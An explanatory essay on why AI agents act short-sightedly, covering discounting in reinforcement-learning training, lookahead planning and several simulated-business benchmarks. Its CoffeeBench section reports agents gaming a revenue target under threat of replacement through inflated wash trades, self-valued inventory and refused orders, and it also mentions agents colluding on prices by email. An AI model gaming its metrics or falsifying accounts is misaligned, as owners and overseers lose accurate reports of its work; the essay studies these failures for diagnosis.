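Gₜ = γ^(T−t) R + rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γ^(T−t) r_T,

where the r terms are any rewards for single turns. If only the final result earns a reward, the first turn of a successful attempt gets γ^(T−1). With γ = 0.95 that is 0.63 for a 10-turn attempt and 0.23 for a 30-turn attempt.

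Learning depends on how each turn's credit compares with the average. If these two attempts are the whole group, the average over their 40 turns is about 0.59. All ten turns of the short attempt get more credit than that. The first 19 turns of the long attempt get less, so training makes those actions less likely even though they led to a success.

The same weights can favor an unreliable shortcut over a reliable method. Seen from the first turn, a 10-turn shortcut that works with probability p is worth 0.63p, and a 30-turn method that always works is worth 0.23. The shortcut has the higher value whenever p is above 36%, though few users would accept a method that fails six times in ten to save 20 tool calls.

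A γ closer to 1 penalizes delay much less. *IterResearch* (2025) describes a research agent trained with γ = 0.995. The third step of a successful attempt gets a credit of 0.99 if the attempt took five steps and 0.918 if it took 20. At that setting, the shortcut above would have to work more than 90% of the time for training to favor it. The agent's attempts became 5.7% shorter on average.

*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that, for any finite set of policies (rules for choosing actions), there is a threshold for γ below 1. When γ is above the threshold, the best policy under discounting is the one most likely to succeed, with ties going to the policy with the shortest expected length. When γ is below it, the best policy under discounting can be a faster one that is less likely to succeed. The threshold depends on the task. In the example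 above, γ would have to exceed about 0.9995 to rule out a shortcut that works 99% of the time.

### What discounting cost on AppWorld

In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off on AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps with automatic checks for each task. They trained Qwen3.5 models of 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters on 90 tasks, with eight attempts per task and at most 50 turns per attempt. The main test used 168 other tasks.

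The method reruns the checks after every turn and rewards the turn for any change in the share that pass. The alarm task has three checks, and each alarm the agent fixes earns a sixth of a point. An attempt that fixes two alarms and forgets the third scores 0.33, while one that only reads the list and stops scores 0. With a discount factor of γ = 1, a turn's credit is the final reward plus the progress still to come, however many turns that takes.

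The researchers then repeated the training with γ = 0.95. They did the same with GiGPO, an earlier method that compares turns at the same stage of a task and uses γ = 0.95 by default. The table gives the percentage of test tasks completed, as the mean and standard deviation over three training runs.

| Training method | 4B | 9B | 35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.32 ± 1.27 | 72.79 ± 0.96 | 75.00 ± 0.61 |
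| ProCredit, γ = 1 | 71.53 ± 0.48 | 78.15 ± 2.61 | 78.65 ± 0.85 |
| ProCredit, γ = 0.95 | 68.48 ± 2.53 | 68.20 ± 5.66 | 65.13 ± 7.37 |
| GiGPO, γ = 1 | 64.66 ± 5.09 | 75.30 ± 1.95 | 74.40 ± 5.17 |
| GiGPO, γ = 0.95 | 64.53 ± 3.78 | 69.77 ± 2.21 | 56.99 ± 3.28 |

Discounting lowered ProCredit's performance by about 3, 10 and 13.5 percentage points. At the two larger sizes, ProCredit with discounting did worse than GRPO, which uses no information about progress. The discounted runs also varied more, so the exact size of the loss is uncertain. But GiGPO also did worse with discounting at the same two sizes, so the loss is unlikely to be specific to one method.

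The discounted agents took fewer turns. Their attempts were 9% shorter than GRPO's at 4B and 20% shorter at 9B, whereas with γ = 1 the lengths stayed close to GRPO's. Ma and colleagues then sorted the test tasks by how often the GRPO agents had solved them:

| Model and tasks | Turns, γ = 1 | Turns, γ = 0.95 | Success, γ = 1 | Success, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, easy | 18.4 | 15.5 | 93.3% | 92.6% |
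| 4B, medium | 23.9 | 20.2 | 73.8% | 69.0% |
| 4B, hard | 33.7 | 29.3 | 20.2% | 17.9% |
| 9B, easy | 16.4 | 14.0 | 95.2% | 88.6% |
| 9B, medium | 21.5 | 18.0 | 78.7% | 64.8% |
| 9B, hard | 31.2 | 24.1 | 19.4% | 9.8% |

On hard tasks, the 9B agent took seven fewer turns and succeeded half as often. It also lost 6.6 points on easy tasks, so the researchers' description of those tasks as almost unaffected is true only of the 4B model. An average over mostly easy tasks would hide much of the loss on hard ones, so a developer should compare success separately for tasks that need few turns and tasks that need many.

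Ma and colleagues call the mechanism a length tax. Adding a turn that changes nothing in the apps delays every later reward by one turn, which multiplies that reward's contribution to earlier credit by γ. At γ = 0.95, each such turn reduces the contribution by 5%, whatever the turn's purpose. Suppose a second look at the alarm list would raise the chance of success from 90% to 94%. Discounting reduces the 94% to 0.95 × 94%, or about 89%, so the agent gets a higher discounted reward by skipping the look. A user would want the check if it took a few seconds and prevented a missed alarm.

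The training data shows that discounting penalized longer attempts. In groups where every attempt succeeded, the shortest attempt had the highest average credit 92% to 94% of the time. When the researchers recalculated the credit for the same attempts with γ = 1, that share fell to between 5% and 16%. A developer can run this check before paying for another round of training.

Discounting only the all-success groups, where attempts differ only in length, still lowered the 9B model's score from 78.15% to 73.64% and the 35B model's from 78.65% to 74.31%. The 4B model's score did not fall. The larger models may have learned to be brief on tasks where brevity was harmless, then done the same on tasks that needed more turns. The theorem about thresholds describes the best possible policy, so it doesn't rule out such side effects in a trained model.

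The experiment compares only two values of γ, so it doesn't show where between 0.95 and 1 the loss begins. The discount also applies only to the credit for single turns. ProCredit adds a second score that compares whole attempts without discounting, and some of the loss may come from the conflict between the two scores.

### Where a discount factor helps

Discounting led a model to learn a better strategy in a guessing game. In *GEM*, Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-1.7B to find a hidden number between 1 and 50, with the game answering "higher" or "lower" after each guess. The best strategy is binary search, which halves the remaining range each time and never needs more than six guesses. Lower values of the discount factor γ led to shorter games, close to the length of a binary search.

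In one sample game with γ = 0.9, the model guessed 25, 12, 18, 21 and 23, which left only 22. In another with γ = 0.999, it began with 14 and 22, later repeated a guess, and used up its ten tries. The difference in how training credits early guesses may explain this. At γ = 0.9, the first guess gets a credit of 0.59 in a six-guess win and 0.39 in a ten-guess win. At γ = 0.999, the credits are 0.995 and 0.991, so training hardly distinguishes a good strategy from a clumsy one.

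This doesn't contradict the AppWorld result. In the guessing game, a better strategy makes extra guesses unnecessary, so a more skilled agent finishes in fewer turns, whereas many of the turns in AppWorld's harder tasks are necessary. Liu and colleagues used γ = 0.9 for games and search questions and γ = 1 for their other tasks. Their evidence for the benefit comes from one small model on one game, which is enough to show that a low γ can help but provides little evidence about longer tasks.

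### Limits and penalties in place of a discount

Most language-model training uses no discounting. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of training methods, found that nearly all frameworks set the discount factor γ to 1 and that researchers rarely try other values. Every attempt ends, so the total reward stays finite without discounting.

There are other exceptions. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) discounts rewards from one turn to the next. According to *Kimi Researcher*, Moonshot AI trained its research agent with a factor that gives less credit to the early steps of longer correct attempts. But if an agent trained with γ = 1 acts short-sightedly, something other than discounting must be the cause, so a discount factor can't explain short-sightedness in general.

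Developers who leave the discount factor γ at 1 often limit length in other ways. Yang and colleagues describe ThinkPrune, which gives zero reward to any response above a set number of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) and lowers that number as training goes on. DAPO subtracts more from the reward the further a response runs over a threshold. Liu and colleagues note that developers who train agents with GRPO adjust the maximum number of turns to make the agents efficient.

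These rules also trade off quick results against slow ones, but the weight they give a result changes with delay in a different way. The next table applies example settings to the earlier choice between a 10-turn shortcut and a 30-turn method that always works. The per-turn penalty applies to failures as well as successes.

| Rule | Value of success in 10 turns | Value of success in 30 turns | Shortcut wins if it works more than |
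|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1, no limit | 1 | 1 | never wins |
| γ = 0.995 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 90% of the time |
| Charge of 0.01 a turn | 0.90 | 0.70 | 80% of the time |
| γ = 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.23 | 36% of the time |
| Limit of 20 turns | 1 | 0 | 0% of the time |

A hard limit of 20 turns doesn't push an agent that can finish in 19 to finish sooner, but it rules out any method that needs 21. During training, the agent never succeeds at tasks that need more turns than the limit, so it has no successful examples of longer methods to learn from. If partial progress also earns reward, the agent learns to collect as much reward as it can before the cutoff.

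A limit's effect also depends on its unit. A limit on tokens discourages thinking, a limit on turns discourages looking things up, and a limit on minutes discourages waiting for a slow test to finish. None of these limits reflects how much a delay matters to the user unless someone sets it with her in mind. LCPO, another method in the survey, comes closest because it trains a model to respect a length budget stated in the prompt, which the user could set herself.

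Removing every limit and penalty would still not make an agent consider the long-term effects on its user, because outcomes after the last turn count only if the final checks measure them. For example, AppWorld can check that the alarm is set for 06:00, but it gives no extra credit to an agent that noticed the user's train leaves at 06:10.

### Choosing the action that looks best now

An agent may also ignore later consequences because it judges each action on its own. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang and colleagues use a single choice between two actions to prove that the resulting loss has no upper limit. Neither action gives an immediate reward, but the agent's scoring rule prefers action a to action b. Action a leads to a dead end, while b leads to a state where the next action earns a reward of M. The agent takes a and gets nothing, so it loses M, which can be arbitrarily large.

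The proof assumes that the score may carry no information about what comes later. If the score accurately estimated all future reward, always taking the highest-scoring action would be the best possible policy. Reinforcement learning on final results tries to make a model account for later outcomes when it chooses an action. How badly stepwise choice does in practice therefore depends on how much the model's judgments already account for those outcomes.

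Wang and colleagues tested this with questions about a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between people, places and things. To find where a film's director studied, for example, an agent starts at the film, follows a link to the director, and then follows one to a university. They gave the agent a part of the graph that always contained a path to the answer, so failures could not be due to missing facts. They kept the model fixed, by default Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and changed only how the agent chose which links to follow.

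The paper calls a first link a myopic trap if it scored among the best on immediate relevance but made the answer unreachable or much further away. Every question also had a first link that was not a trap. The paper compares choosing one step at a time with beam search, which keeps the eight best-scoring partial paths, with a simple two-step lookahead, and with FLARE, its own planning method.

| Method | Chose a trap first | Average step of the first error | Reached the answer after an error |
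|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise choice | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% |
| Two-step lookahead | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% |

The methods performed equally well when the researchers forced them to start with a correct link, and all of them failed when forced to start with a trap. On these questions, much of the difference between the methods came from the first choice.

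The researchers picked traps that scored well on immediate relevance, so a method that follows immediate relevance was bound to choose many of them. The 55.6% figure therefore doesn't estimate how often ordinary tasks mislead an agent. The trap rate is also an incomplete measure of planning. Beam search chose traps more often than stepwise choice did but answered more questions correctly (63.3% against 59.8% on the set where scores were lowest), apparently because keeping several paths open made up for some bad starts.

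### Looking ahead with FLARE

FLARE has the agent simulate possible futures before it chooses each action. The model first proposes up to eight actions, and the program simulates 16 continuations, each up to three steps deep, favoring branches that have done well so far and branches it has rarely tried. A language model then compares the simulated paths and scores each one as a whole.

The program passes each path's score back to every action along it, so that an action's value is the average score of the paths that run through it. If the paths through one link score 0.2 and 0.4 and those through another score 0.5 and 0.9, the links' values are 0.3 and 0.7, and the agent chooses the second even if the first looked more relevant. It takes only that action, then plans again from there, which lets it correct a poor forecast about the third step before reaching it.

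Averaged across four models and two agent frameworks, accuracy rose from 59.8% with stepwise choice to 71.8% with FLARE on one set of questions, from 78.2% to 89.9% on a second and from 76.5% to 87.8% on a third. On the first set, Llama 3.1 8B with FLARE nearly matched GPT-4o choosing stepwise in one framework (58.1% against 58.2%) and beat it in the other (73.9% against 68.6%). The remaining failures with FLARE came mostly from going in circles or stopping too soon.

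Planning ahead this way takes computation. With the 8B model, FLARE used about 21,000 tokens on average when it considered a short list of actions, and about 61,000 to reach similar accuracy when it considered every available action. The extra computation is worthwhile for the person served only if a mistake would be worse for them than the added expense.

A planner with limited depth can still miss a reward just beyond that depth. Wang and colleagues show that a planner which counts only the next k rewards in a task of H steps can lose at least ⌊(H−1)/(k+1)⌋ times the largest single reward (the brackets mean rounding down). With k = 3 and H = 31, that is seven times the largest reward. This is again a worst case, in which each reward lies one step beyond those the planner counts.

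### How far this carries over to frontier agents

Most of the graph questions in the two sets whose lengths the researchers describe need one to four links, so looking three steps ahead covers most of the task. The hard AppWorld tasks took the agents more than 30 turns, so three steps would cover about a tenth of each one.

The graph is also fully known, so a simulated move has the same result as a real one. An agent that negotiates with a supplier has to guess the reply, and its guesses get worse with each step further ahead. It also can't try sending an email or spending money and then take it back. Wang and colleagues argue that planning needs only futures that an agent can simulate and evaluate, not accurate long-range predictions. That is plausible, but their experiments on graphs don't test it, because the simulations in them are perfect.

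One test of FLARE outside graphs used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks where some reasonable-looking actions lead to dead ends. An agent that alternated written reasoning with actions succeeded 61.3% of the time, and adding FLARE raised this to 77.8%. An agent trained by reinforcement learning, which reasoned before acting but ran no explicit search, reached 77.4%. On a set of 200 tasks, the gap between the last two is less than one task. The comparison is loose because the agents differ in more than how they plan, but it suggests that training can provide much of the foresight that search adds while an agent works.

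Today's leading agents also learn by reinforcement on long tasks, and they write out long reasoning in which they can compare consequences before they act. They fit the description of an agent that scores each action in isolation less well than an 8B model choosing links does, so the trap rates should not be applied to them. A better test would put such forks into the agents' own long tasks, with the consequences 5, 20 or 100 turns later, and record the first irreversible mistake as well as the final score.

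The problem is most likely to persist where training never rewarded the later result. An agent whose rewards all arrived within 50 turns has practiced avoiding dead ends within that span. For a consequence that arrives next month, it must rely on what it learned about the world from text, and it has not learned from reward how much weight to give that knowledge.

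## Agents running a business for a simulated year

An agent running a business has many chances to trade money this week against money next year. Each real-world trial would take a year and be expensive, so researchers have agents run companies in simulators, where a year can pass in about an hour. In these tests, the agent acts for the company's imaginary owner, and the scoring rule represents what that owner wants.

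### 500 days at a software company

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) puts each agent in charge of a fictional company that sells software subscriptions. The company starts with $1M and no customers. The agent sets prices, buys advertising, pays for product development and customer support, and negotiates with large clients. Its score is the cash in the bank after 500 simulated days, and the run ends early if cash falls below zero.

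Most spending comes well before the income it produces. Customers pay monthly, research projects take days or weeks, and a customer who dislikes the product may not cancel until the next bill. Competitors keep raising the quality customers expect, so a company that stops improving its product gradually loses customers. In Claude Fable 5's best run, cash fell to about $626,000 by day 30 before the early spending began to pay off.

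The researchers ran each of 16 models three times, always with the same random seed (the number that fixes the simulator's chance events). Of the 48 runs, 25 ended in bankruptcy. Only three models finished any run with more than the $1M they started with.

| Agent | Closing cash, best run | Bankrupt runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | $15.76M | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.63M | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.31M | 2 of 3 |
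| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.40M | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $0.37M | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $0.07M | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | $0.03M | 2 of 3 |

An owner gets only one run, so a model's best run is a poor guide to what the owner should expect. GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt around day 190 in both runs other than its best, so its average over the three was about $3.8M. Qwen 3.7 Max never went bankrupt, but even its best run lost 63% of the owner's money.

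The fixed rule beat every model without using a language model. It kept prices constant and spent $6,000 a day improving the product for one customer group. From day 20 it also spent $750 a day on advertising to that group. It stopped both kinds of spending if cash fell to $100,000, a floor it would have reached in about four months without any revenue. The comparison favours the rule, because Chen and colleagues chose it as the best of 24 versions on the same seed and let it use advertising-channel data that the agents couldn't see. Even so, the result shows that steady investment could earn far more than most agents did.

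Claude Opus 4.7 did nearly the opposite. Its notes show that it repeatedly chose to spend less, wait and protect its cash. Idle cash earned nothing in the simulator, and this seemingly patient approach gave up income that later customers would have brought. GPT-5.5's result needs a different explanation, because it had $6.58M partway through its best run and ended with $33,000.

Chen and colleagues also tested foresight by having each agent predict, every simulated week, how much cash it would have four weeks later. Over the first four weeks, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 had much smaller errors than Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20, three models that went bankrupt in every run. Poor forecasts may therefore explain some of the weaker models' failures, though a comparison of five models can't establish that. A company that spends little is also easier to forecast than one that is growing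 quickly.

In another test, the researchers shortened the simulation to 50 days and told the agents to maximize cash over that period. No model finished with more cash than it started with. The researchers conclude that the models struggle even with short-term goals, but the agents may instead have invested as if they had more time. Spending that pays off only after day 50 reduces the final cash total, so an agent that keeps spending this way gives more weight to later outcomes than its principal does. Comparing how much each agent spent on development in the 50-day and year-long simulations would help distinguish this from poor management.

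### What closing cash leaves out

In the three leading models' best runs, GPT-5.6 Sol gained customers fastest but gradually lost them all by day 420. Opus 4.8 built a large customer base early but had no customers from about the middle of the run. Fable 5 kept a smaller customer base into the final week.

Sol's $11.3M might satisfy an owner who wanted to close the company and keep the money, but one who wanted a lasting business would have nothing left to run. Chen and colleagues describe the three patterns as different ways to reach high closing cash, so this reading is an inference from their data on customer numbers. It depends on what those customers are worth at the end of the year, which the score sets at zero.

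Suppose a company has 10,000 customers who each pay $20 a month, and one month remains before the final score. If the agent spends $60,000 that month to keep the product competitive, 90% of customers stay. If it skips this spending, it still collects the month's payments, but every customer leaves afterwards. A score based on closing cash rewards the agent for skipping the spending, because it ends the month with $200,000 instead of $140,000.

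The owner should add the value of the customers who remain:

V = n × m / (1 − γs),

where n is the number of customers left, m is the monthly profit from each, s is the share who stay each month, and γ is the owner's monthly discount factor. Here n is 9,000, m is $14 and s is 0.9. With γ = 0.99, each customer is worth 14/0.109, or about $128, and all of them together are worth about $1.16M. The agent has saved $60,000 by destroying something worth 19 times as much.

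The same saving would be right if the owner planned to close the company that day, since V would then be zero, or if the remaining customers were worth less than about $6.67 each. An agent can't work out the best plan until it knows what the owner intends to do with the company.

The customers in CEO-Bench may not have been worth much by the end. On day 469, Fable 5 had about 7,060 customers and $12.59M in cash, and it wrote a program to forecast its last few weeks. The central forecast was that cash would reach only $12.60M, so the customers were barely covering the cost of serving them. Fable 5 also planned to cut spending on operations, which includes customer support, from $35,000 in week 68 to $14,000 in week 71. The planned cut looks like an end effect, even though Fable 5 kept its customers longer than the other two.

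It is also unclear whether Sol and Opus 4.8 chose to let their customers leave. Chen and colleagues write that Opus 4.8 turned to "harvesting" after its early growth, which suggests a choice. But a program Opus 4.8 wrote on day 231 recorded that all of the roughly 10,600 customers in one group had cancelled when they came up for renewal. An agent may decide to stop investing and then be unable to win customers back once competitors have overtaken its product.

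The researchers could test whether the score caused the decline by changing only the score. If they credited each remaining customer at a fair price and the agents then kept their customers, the original score was probably the cause. If the agents still lost customers, the cause was more likely poor management or a market that had become too competitive. An easier check is to tell some agents that the simulation lasts 1,000 days and compare their behavior before day 500 with that of the other agents.

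### Early loyalty and lost notes

A business can also lose future income by choosing the wrong clients. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, with three seeds each, on running a simulated company that takes contracts for one year. The company starts with $200,000 and eight employees, and the model's score is the money left at the end.

Completing a client's tasks builds trust, and full trust halves the work needed for that client's later tasks. Building significant trust takes about five tasks. Working for one client slightly reduces trust with the others, so an agent does best by choosing a few clients and staying with them.

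An example with invented prices shows why this requires looking ahead. Suppose an agent's first task for any client takes ten days. An agent that stays with one client finishes its next four tasks in nine, eight, seven and six days, then takes five days for each task after that, and earns $5,000 a task. A second agent always takes the best offer from a new client, so it earns $6,000 a task, but each one takes ten days.

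| Working days | Loyal agent | Agent that takes the best offer |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | $10,000 | $12,000 |
| 30 | $15,000 | $18,000 |
| 40 | $25,000 | $24,000 |
| 250 | $235,000 | $150,000 |

An agent that plans 30 days ahead would choose the higher offers and earn much less over the year. In the benchmark, the most successful models concentrated on one or two clients early and pulled ahead of the others after about 60 days. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with $1.27M on average, GLM-5 with $1.21M and GPT-5.4 with just over $1M. Seven of the 12 models finished with less than the $200,000 they started with.

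About a third of the clients are traps. They offer attractive payments, but once the agent accepts a task, the work grows to at least three times the stated amount, so the agent almost always misses the deadline. It then loses standing in that line of work and pays a penalty of 35% of the advertised reward. The simulator never identifies these clients, so the agent has to learn which ones they are from its failures.

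An agent also has to remember what it learns. Each agent sees only its last 20 turns, plus a scratchpad for permanent notes. If it learns that a client is a trap but doesn't write that down, the lesson disappears after 20 turns. Suppose the lesson would save an amount c on every later turn. With 300 turns left, it is worth 300c, but an agent that forgets it after 20 turns gains only 20c, or about 7% of that. A planner that discounts an endless series of savings with γ = 0.95 also values it at 20c. Failing to write the note therefore costs the owner as much as heavy discounting would, even if the agent gives later turns full weight.

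The three best models wrote on their scratchpads more often than most of the others, and they accepted trap tasks about a quarter as often as the next best model. In two-thirds of all runs, the notes never mentioned avoiding any client. He et al. call scratchpad use the strongest predictor of success, but this is a correlation, and a better model may both take more notes and make better decisions.

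Memory loss can't explain every repeated mistake either. The agents could look up their success rate with each client at any time, and they were instructed to check it. Longer memory also didn't help steadily, though it should have if forgetting were the main problem. Raising it from 20 turns to 30 increased GPT-5.4 Mini's final funds by 123% and Gemini 3 Flash's by 27%, but reduced GPT-5.4's. Each of the four models tested had a best memory length and did worse when it could see more turns than that.

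Some agents wrote correct notes and then ignored them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that it should work on one task at a time, then accepted four tasks on the next turn. It did this partly because its instructions encouraged it to run several tasks at once when possible. Over the run it averaged about seven at once, and 41% of its failed tasks would have succeeded with the full staff. Grok 4.20 correctly noted that the company had a month of money left. Later, with six days of money left, it accepted work from a client for whom it had never completed a task.

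He and colleagues compare the models with a greedy rule that takes the highest-paying task and assigns everyone to it. The rule never checks a client's history, so it can't screen out trap tasks. They plot its average result beside the models' but don't state the amount. Gemini 3 Flash gives a rough idea of what such a routine can earn, because it repeated nearly the same steps every turn and rarely inspected a task. It accepted 12 trap tasks, failed all of them, and still finished with $394,000 on average. Opus 4.6 earned more than three times as much by choosing its clients and keeping track of them. But Gemini 3 Flash did better than most of the models that planned more elaborately, so an owner can earn more from an agent that consistently follows a simple routine than from one that makes a good plan and abandons it.

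### Mistaken dates and cheap suppliers

A patient agent with a good plan will still act short-sightedly if it has the wrong end date. *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) had eight models run an online shop for 365 simulated days, using records of 98,843 real products. On day 282, with 83 days left, an agent using Qwen3.7-Max misremembered day 285 as the end and stopped filling empty places in its shop. It corrected the mistake only when the simulation continued past day 285.

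The agent may have weighed the future correctly, since restocking would have been pointless if the shop had really been about to close. But it behaved just like an agent that gives no weight to anything after day 285. Showing the agent the number of days left each time it makes a decision would prevent this error, but raising its discount factor would not.

An agent can also give up too early. In a run with Kimi K2.6, the agent decided on day 104 that the shop couldn't recover, although it could still have taken useful actions. It had 523 decision points left and took no action in the shop at 355 of them. A run with Claude Opus 4.8 failed more gradually. The agent cut its range from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322 because it believed that removing weak products would send more customers to the rest. Each product in the simulator has its own demand, so the cuts only reduced sales,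 but a more patient agent with the same belief would still have made them.

These runs reflect a large gap between the models and people. The best combination of model and agent software ended with 27.3% of the average net assets of three human participants, none of whom had run an online shop before. The people kept working throughout the year and moved to more expensive products as they earned more cash, while most of the agents became less active.

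The final score in MerchantBench is a better measure than closing cash alone. New orders stop on day 365, but the simulator lets existing orders finish and counts money that customers still owe. An agent therefore gains nothing by refusing a profitable order near the end because the payment would arrive after day 365. The score excludes the shop's customer rating and choice of products, which would matter to an owner who stayed in business.

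Buying cheap supplies can also look like impatience. In *RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), agents run a supermarket for 180 days and choose among five suppliers for each product. Poor quality leads to returns and bad reviews, which reduce later sales. Across all runs, the agents chose the cheapest supplier 55.6% of the time and the one with the best quality 21.5% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from picking at random.

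Agents that saved money on a purchase and paid for returns the next week may have undervalued the future, or they may have misjudged the supplier's quality. They could see each price directly but had to infer quality from reviews and return rates, which they checked less consistently. Showing the agents each supplier's expected cost after returns would help to tell which explanation is right.

Zhang and colleagues recorded what each agent looked up before it placed an order or changed a price. GPT-5.5 checked every category of important evidence before 97% of these actions, while Grok 4.3 never did. GPT-5.5 still set prices about 18% away from the estimated best price. Only GPT-5.5 and one other of the seven models kept the shop open for all 180 days, and GPT-5.5's net worth fell from 30,000 to about 24,400. The researchers reported only each model's best run, so a typical run was probably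 worse.

### Costs that fall after the deadline

An agent can also meet a target by delaying a cost until after someone checks. Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues (2026) created a small coffee market in *CoffeeBench*, with two farms, two roasters and two retailers, each run by a language model. In some tests, they told both roasters that they would be replaced unless they reached $20,000 in revenue within 30 days, and that profit would not count.

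GPT-6 Astra ran one of two rival coffee roasters and proposed that they sell each other the same amount of coffee at an inflated price. When a second copy of GPT-6 Astra ran the other roaster, each company sold the other 30 kg at $1,000 a kilogram, about 60 times the market price. Each recorded $30,000 in revenue, though neither gained anything of value. They agreed to pay after 90 days, which was two months after the test ended.

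This happened in all three runs with two copies of GPT-6 Astra, in all three with Kimi K3.1 Pro running the rival, and in two of three with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused every time, despite having the same target. The prompt told the agents that only revenue mattered, so these results show how they respond to a bad target under pressure. In the main tests, where the goal was net income and there was no threat of replacement, the researchers saw no such trades.

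A target for net income didn't solve the problem by itself. In one version, the accounts listed goods at their purchase price until the company sold them. Two copies of GPT-6 Astra then each sold the other a kilogram of green coffee for $12,000. Each recorded a profit of almost $12,000 and listed the kilogram it had bought as an asset worth $12,000. One of them later turned down real orders from both retailers, because roasting coffee to fill them would have used up the overpriced kilogram and forced it to record a loss.

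Here the score included a value for what remained at the end, but the agents could set that value themselves. The researchers then valued leftover stock at recent market prices when those were lower than its cost. Inflated trades between copies of GPT-6 Astra fell from all three runs to one of three. With Kimi and Gemini as the rivals, they fell from three of six runs to none. The copies of GPT-6 Astra began trying to influence the market price instead. The final value should therefore be based on evidence that the agent doesn't control, such as prices paid by independent buyers. Adding a sentence to the prompt that warned of an audit or prohibited fraud also stopped the inflated trades.

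### How much the planning earned

These studies differ on whether an agent earns more than a simple rule, partly because some use better rules than others.

| Test | Best model result | Simple rule | Stronger comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEO-Bench, 500 days | $12.6M (best run) | $15.8M | $2.2B (rough upper limit) |
| MerchantBench, 365 days | RMB 59,460 (average) | RMB 24,480 | RMB 217,610 (people) |
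| RetailBench, 180 days | 24,351 (best run) | – | 131,510 (rule with hidden information) |
| CoffeeBench, 90 days | $15,925 (average) | $3,163 | about twice the best model (optimistic estimate) |

In MerchantBench, 10 of the 16 combinations of model and software beat the simple rule, and in CoffeeBench five of the eight models did. Some of that gain came from bargaining rather than planning ahead. Claude Sonnet 5.5 won in CoffeeBench largely because it got farmers to accept about $4 a kilogram, while other models paid $5 to $7.

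Vending-Bench, from the testing company Andon Labs, is an earlier and simpler test of the same kind. In its second version, an agent runs one simulated vending machine for a year, and its score is averaged over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page. Chen and colleagues report that Fable 5 turned the starting $500 into about $5,700. They point out that once the agent has found good suppliers and products, a vending business can grow steadily without the large early losses in CEO-Bench. A high score on Vending-Bench is therefore weaker evidence than a high score on CEO-Bench that an agent will invest for a distant return.

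Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports a newer test in which three models ran competing machines for a simulated year. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182. This figure isn't directly comparable with Fable 5's, because competitors change the task. The models also discussed prices by email, and GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price but soon sold below it. An owner couldn't tell from the balances what might follow if regulators or the other companies found those emails.

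### A real shop

Anthropic and Andon Labs have also let models run real shops in Project Vend. Futurism describes a kiosk in a newspaper's offices, where one agent ran the shop and another acted as its chief executive. The agents started with $1,000. The one running the shop ruined the business by ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

Real customers can persuade an agent to give discounts or stock unusual products, whereas simulated customers mostly follow fixed rules. Agreeing to such a request pleases the customer immediately, but the owner may not notice the loss until money runs low. Yet giving something away can also be a sensible investment in future sales.

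Suppose a drink costs the shop $3 and sells for $4, and the agent offers it for $3. The owner gives up $1 of profit now, so the discount has to bring at least one extra full-price sale later to break even. In an office kiosk, where the same people would probably buy drinks anyway, it may bring none. An agent that keeps offering discounts may be too patient because it overestimates the value of goodwill, or it may be trying to please the customer and neglecting the owner's interests.

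Sales records can help decide between these explanations. The owner can have the agent predict how many extra purchases each discount will bring, give the discount to a random half of the customers, and compare their later purchases with the other half's. If the extra sales don't appear and the agent stops offering discounts, it had forecast poorly. If it sees the result and still gives in to every request, better forecasts won't help the owner.

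### Telling short-sightedness from other failures

Low profit alone can't show that an agent undervalues the future, because poor foresight, forgetting or failure to follow a plan can lead to the same choices. A forecast log can help separate these causes. Before each important decision, the agent writes down its main options and what it expects each to leave the owner with next month and at the end of the year. An auditor then compares the forecasts with the agent's choice and with what happened.

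Suppose an agent is deciding whether to cut product development. Cutting would save $50,000 this month.

| What the log shows | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The agent expects to end the year with $900,000 if it keeps spending and $700,000 if it cuts, and it cuts | Too little weight on later results | State the owner's priorities or change the score |
| It expects $950,000 if it cuts, cuts, and ends with $700,000 | Poor forecasting | Give it a reliable forecast |
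| It correctly decides to keep spending, and two months later cuts with no mention of the earlier reasons | Lost memory | Show it the earlier decision again |
| It decides to keep spending and cuts in the same week | Poor execution | Check its actions against its plan |

An auditor needs many logged forecasts to judge their accuracy, because a single bad outcome may be bad luck. The agent may also adjust its forecast to justify a choice it has already made. Repeating the decision with the suggested change gives stronger evidence than the log, because it shows whether the agent behaves differently.

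Each existing test records part of what an auditor would need. In CEO-Bench, agents forecast only their cash, four weeks ahead, under the plan they had already chosen. These forecasts can reveal poor foresight, but they can't show that an agent knew of a better option and rejected it. A four-week forecast also covers the cost of most investments but misses much of the return. The scratchpads in YC-Bench can show whether an agent never wrote down a lesson or wrote it down and ignored it. RetailBench's records show whether an agent looked at the evidence before it acted. CoffeeBench comes closest to isolating the effect of the scoring method, because it changed how leftover stock was valued and the agents' behaviour changed as well.

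By these standards, the clearest failures so far are in memory, execution and beliefs about how the business works. Opus 4.7's hoarding of cash and the preference for cheap suppliers could come from undervaluing the future, but they could also come from not expecting investment or quality to pay off.

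## Coding agents and the cost of later maintenance

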